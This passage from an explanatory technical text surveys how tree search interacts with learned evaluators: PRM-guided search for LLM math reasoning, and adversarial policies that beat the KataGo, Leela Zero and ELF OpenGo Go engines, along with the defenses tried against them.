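Verifiers for written solutions usually learn from solutions that a language model sampled without search, so the same mismatch is possible. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several kinds of tree search with best-of-8 on 23 collections of mathematics problems. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a PRM of the same size from the same developer scored the steps. The table shows each method's average accuracy and average rank, where a lower rank is better.

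| Method | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7% | 3.13 |
| Majority vote of 8 solutions | 71.4% | 4.43 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 3.26 |
| Beam search with 4 survivors, summed scores | 71.9% | 4.00 |
| Best of 6 candidates at every step | 71.6% | 5.74 |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step | 71.2% | 5.09 |
| Adaptive number of candidates at every step | 71.4% | 4.74 |
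| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 10.09 |

No tree search beat best-of-8, although all of them generated considerably more text. Monte Carlo tree search and beam search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but methods that relied on the PRM at every step were. One of these was Cinquin and colleagues' own proposal, which keeps sampling candidates for the next step as long as the expected improvement in the best PRM score justifies the extra computation. Finding steps with higher scores didn't help, because the scores poorly predicted which steps would lead to a right answer.

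For 79.8 percent of problems, at least one of eight independent solutions was correct. Best-of-8 therefore lost about 7 percentage points by choosing a wrong solution when a correct one was available. An exact final check would recover those points without any tree search.

The PRM's scores were less reliable the further a step was from the end of the solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline is unavoidable, since even a perfect verifier can't predict which later steps the base model will sample. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data.

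Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank among the tree searches, probably because it never uses the PRM's unreliable scores for early steps. Unlike AlphaZero, this version continues every simulation to a finished solution and averages only the PRM's scores for those solutions. The study covers one base model, one PRM and small budgets, and Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result only for PRMs with similar weaknesses.

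### What happens as simulations increase

MuZero provides some of the clearest measurements of how more search affects play in games. Its developers trained it in Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second, and it kept getting stronger with up to 100 times as much search time. On 57 Atari games, it improved only slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then declined a little. The developers suspect its learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. MuZero also uses a network to predict the consequences of its actions, so the decline could come from errors in those predictions rather than in the value estimates.

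There is little comparable evidence for language models. Researchers have plotted learned and true reward against N for best-of-N sampling, but such curves are hard to find for Monte Carlo tree search, even in work from 2026. One of the closest results comes from *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026), which uses tree search to choose the order in which a diffusion language model fills in the parts of a solution. Increasing the number of simulations ninefold, from 30 to 270, raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by less than 2 percent, while exploring more widely helped much more.

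Such a plateau has at least two explanations. The search may have run out of better solutions, or it may be finding solutions that score higher without being better. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. If the learned score also levels off, the first explanation is more likely. If the score keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the search is exploiting the verifier's errors.

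## Opponents trained to exploit Go engines

The error bound for Monte Carlo tree search allows for the value network's largest error, but ordinary games rarely reach a position where that error occurs. An opponent trained against a particular engine can bring about such a position in nearly every game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, but lose to human amateurs.

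### Exploitability

The exploitability of a player is how much it loses, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best suited to beating it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as the average over both sides of the game of

v* − v(π, b(π)).

Here π is the player's strategy, and b(π) is the best response, the opposing strategy that gives π its lowest average result. That result is v(π, b(π)), and v* is the result that perfect play guarantees.

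In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins every game. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. The rock player and the random player average a score of 0 against each other, so their match results don't show that one is more exploitable.

In Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, v* averages 0.5 over the two colors. An engine that wins 3 percent of its games against some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47. The true figure may be higher because a better opponent may exist.

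Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues approximate one by keeping the engine fixed and training an opponent against it with reinforcement learning. In two small games where they could also compute the exact best response, their trained opponents achieved between 86 and nearly 100 percent of the possible gain.

The exact figure would be of little use in judging a Go engine anyway. If a deterministic engine loses even one game, an opponent can repeat the winning moves forever, so the engine is as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking instead at how much training it takes to find a weakness.

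### Why training finds the largest errors

An engine in a winning position can lose only by choosing a losing move over a winning one. Suppose a winning move has a true value of 1 and a losing move has a true value of 0, and the engine plays the move it rates highest. By the earlier bound for learned judges, the amount by which it overrates the losing move plus the amount by which it underrates the winning move must be at least 1. So whenever a weak opponent wins from a losing position, the engine must have misrated moves by a very large amount, even after searching.

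Reinforcement learning makes behavior that led to a win more frequent. An opponent that plays Go badly can win only if the engine makes errors large enough to lose to it, so its training amounts to a search for positions where the engine makes such errors. A mistake that affects one ordinary game in a million hardly changes the engine's average error, but a trained opponent can try to provoke it in every game.

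This search needs some early wins to learn from. When Timbers and colleagues attacked an AlphaZero-style chess agent, their opponent learned to exploit a version of the agent from early in its training. The opponent didn't learn to exploit later versions, probably because it never won a game against them.

In Go, the trained opponent learned to exploit the AlphaZero agent no matter how many simulations the agent used, although the exploit took longer to find when the agent used more. The agent passed at the end of the game in a position that its network rated as a certain win but that was a loss under the scoring rules. In one case, the search lowered the estimated value of passing to 0.23, but passing already had the most visits by then, so the agent still passed.

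According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of this attack won 90 percent of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at a level between strong professional and slightly superhuman, which leaves open whether a clearly superhuman engine would have the same weakness.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

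KataGo learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Without search, its network plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked is superhuman with more than about 128 visits per move.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The opponent they trained could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained it only on positions where it was the opponent's turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

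The opponent also uses tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the other player will choose good moves, but this one samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's network and uses the usual selection rule only for the opponent's own moves. It can therefore find a trap that a competent player would avoid but KataGo would not.

The opponent started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions from KataGo's training and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. They then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The opponent's network is so small that it evaluates a position with about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's network uses.

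### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use, most dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches stones of both colors counts for neither player.

The first opponent secures one corner and leaves a few weak stones scattered across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passes as if it had already won, the opponent passes too, and the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of the games. On average, the network predicted a 135-point win when KataGo was one move away from an 86-point loss.

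Training this opponent took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 160 games in one test against KataGo without search, but only 15.3 percent of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move.

Part of that drop occurred because the opponent's search modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the opponent simulated KataGo's search, it won 87.8 percent of games against KataGo at 8 visits, but only 8 percent at 16. Giving the opponent more search without this simulation didn't help.

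A small search can correct this error because the refutation is short. If KataGo passes and the opponent passes, the game is over, and the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack with a simple rule that prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the outcome. The opponent then lost all 1,000 test games.

### The cyclic attack

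A second opponent, trained against KataGo with this rule in place, found a different weakness. In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, and the other player captures a group by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

The attack starts with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the opponent encloses the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere and builds a huge lead. The opponent then captures the whole ring and wins.

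KataGo could usually save the ring easily, for example by capturing the small group inside it. Wang and colleagues think even people who have played for only a few months might find the right move. But for most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, which supports the idea that the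 ring shape itself causes the error.

The table shows how often the cyclic attack beat KataGo without the passing rule. The opponent used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between 82 and 72 percent could be chance, because there were only 50 games at each of the two highest settings. The fall from 97 percent is clear, but small for a 2,400-fold increase in search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

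Wang and colleagues estimate that training the opponent took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2 percent as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the 14 percent figure to 10 percent.

The opponent won despite being weak at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached about the rank of a novice.

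### Other engines and human players

The same opponent, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines. The opponent was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of the engine it faced.

People can use the strategy much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on the server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more engines.

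The attack therefore doesn't depend on one network's weights or on an exact sequence of moves. Many engines share the error, so checking one engine's evaluation with another might not reveal it.

### Which errors more search corrects

KataGo's network evaluates the ring incorrectly in nearly every position before the capture, so the search can't remove the error by averaging. Each simulation adds another value that is too high unless it reaches the capture or one of the few earlier positions where the network's value is correct.

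Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning in every position before the capture and a 1 percent chance afterward. If 1 percent of the simulations after a careless move reach the capture, the move's average is still 98 percent. A safe move that the network rates at 95 percent looks better only when more than about 4 percent of those simulations reach it. Once the search finds the capture, it visits the opponent's winning moves more often and the average falls quickly. This may explain why KataGo's evaluation collapses suddenly.

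Wang and colleagues measured how much search it takes to reach this point. They chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits, each at its last chance to win, and gave it more search:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an early version of the opponent, which had trained against at most 256 visits. More training lengthened the gap between KataGo's last chance and the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in 25 games that the early version won, and 8.4 moves in 25 games that the final version won against ten million visits.

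If five moves look plausible at every turn, looking eight moves ahead instead of six raises the number of possible sequences from about 16,000 to 390,000. The search doesn't examine them evenly, but a network that rates the ring as safe does little to guide it toward the sequences that show the danger.

In a final test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Unlimited search would find the right moves, but these results suggest that no practical amount would be enough.

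### Three defenses

KataGo's developers began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022, starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new network with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

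In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later KataGo networks and added two of their own. The table gives their main results, along with the computation used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defended network.

| Defended network | Attack | Cost | Visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
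| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
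| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

**Hand-made positions.** After a year of training on ring positions, the December 2023 network was still vulnerable to new cyclic attacks and to an unrelated "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 percent to zero, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. A new opponent that built a larger, elongated ring then won 56 percent of its games, even at 65,536 visits.

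Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the KataGo network against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network. The network played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

With 16 or more visits, each new network usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But the final attacker won 42 percent of its games against the last network even when that network used 65,536 visits, far more than the maximum of 512 the attacker had faced in training.

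All the attackers used rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others. The network seems to have learned the particular examples instead of the general idea.

The rounds provided some protection. Two attackers trained separately against the last network won 81 and 91 percent of their games at 512 visits, but only about 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The rounds also made the network slightly weaker in general, and the original KataGo network beat it in 66 percent of their games at 4,096 visits.

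Over the nine rounds, training the defenders also took much less compute than training the attackers (282 GPU-days compared with 5,114). Since defending against a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but someone would first have to find those attacks.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points and spreads it across the board layer by layer. That could explain why it misjudges large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go engine from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

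The new engine reached about the level of the best human players, but an opponent adapted to beat it with a cyclic attack won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even before this adaptation, when the opponent had trained only against KataGo, it won 2.5 percent at 512 visits. Training the opponent took more computation in total than training the engine, but most of that was spent before the adaptation, which took less computation than training the engine.

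Convolution is therefore not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an engine that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. An attacker can also lead the engine to positions its own search rarely reached during training. The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and further training made it stronger but no less vulnerable.

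The defenses made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues tested whether extra search would then be enough. As a baseline, they measured how quickly each network improved against a fixed copy of itself when it received more visits. The networks needed more extra visits to reach the same win rate against the strongest attackers than against the fixed copies.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing a larger type of network. The exact win rates may not apply to current versions.

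### Evenly matched but not equally exploitable

In other games too, a player's results against ordinary opponents can hide how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues played a nearly perfect strategy against a poorly trained agent in a small version of poker. The strategy won 0.72 chips per game, only 30 percent of what a best response could have won, because it was designed to avoid losses rather than to exploit this agent's mistakes.

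*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compares two agents for a card game in which players hide their hands. ByteRL, the reigning champion program, chooses its moves with a network, without search. Rubin's agent considers several plans for its turn. It tests each one against a sample of cards the opponent might hold, simulates one reply and scores the result with a learned value network.

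This kind of search has no guarantee in games with hidden information, even with unlimited computation. It treats the hidden cards in each sample as known, so it can favor a plan that works only if the player later learns which sample is real. It might therefore create new weaknesses.

In one test, Rubin's agent, which uses search, won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an attacker against each agent, using a published method that had already beaten ByteRL. The attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1 percent of its games, while the one trained against Rubin's agent won only 61.9 percent.

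The comparison probably overstates the benefit of search. In the attack, Rubin's agent knew which cards were in the other player's deck, but in the even match it had to guess. In another test, that knowledge raised the agent's win rate against ByteRL from 50.5 to 59.6 percent. The two agents also used different networks, and Rubin's comparison didn't include an attack on the new network without search.

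When the agent sampled 64 possible hands instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose from 61.9 to 69.3 percent. More samples average out bad guesses about the hidden cards, but they don't correct the value network's repeated errors.
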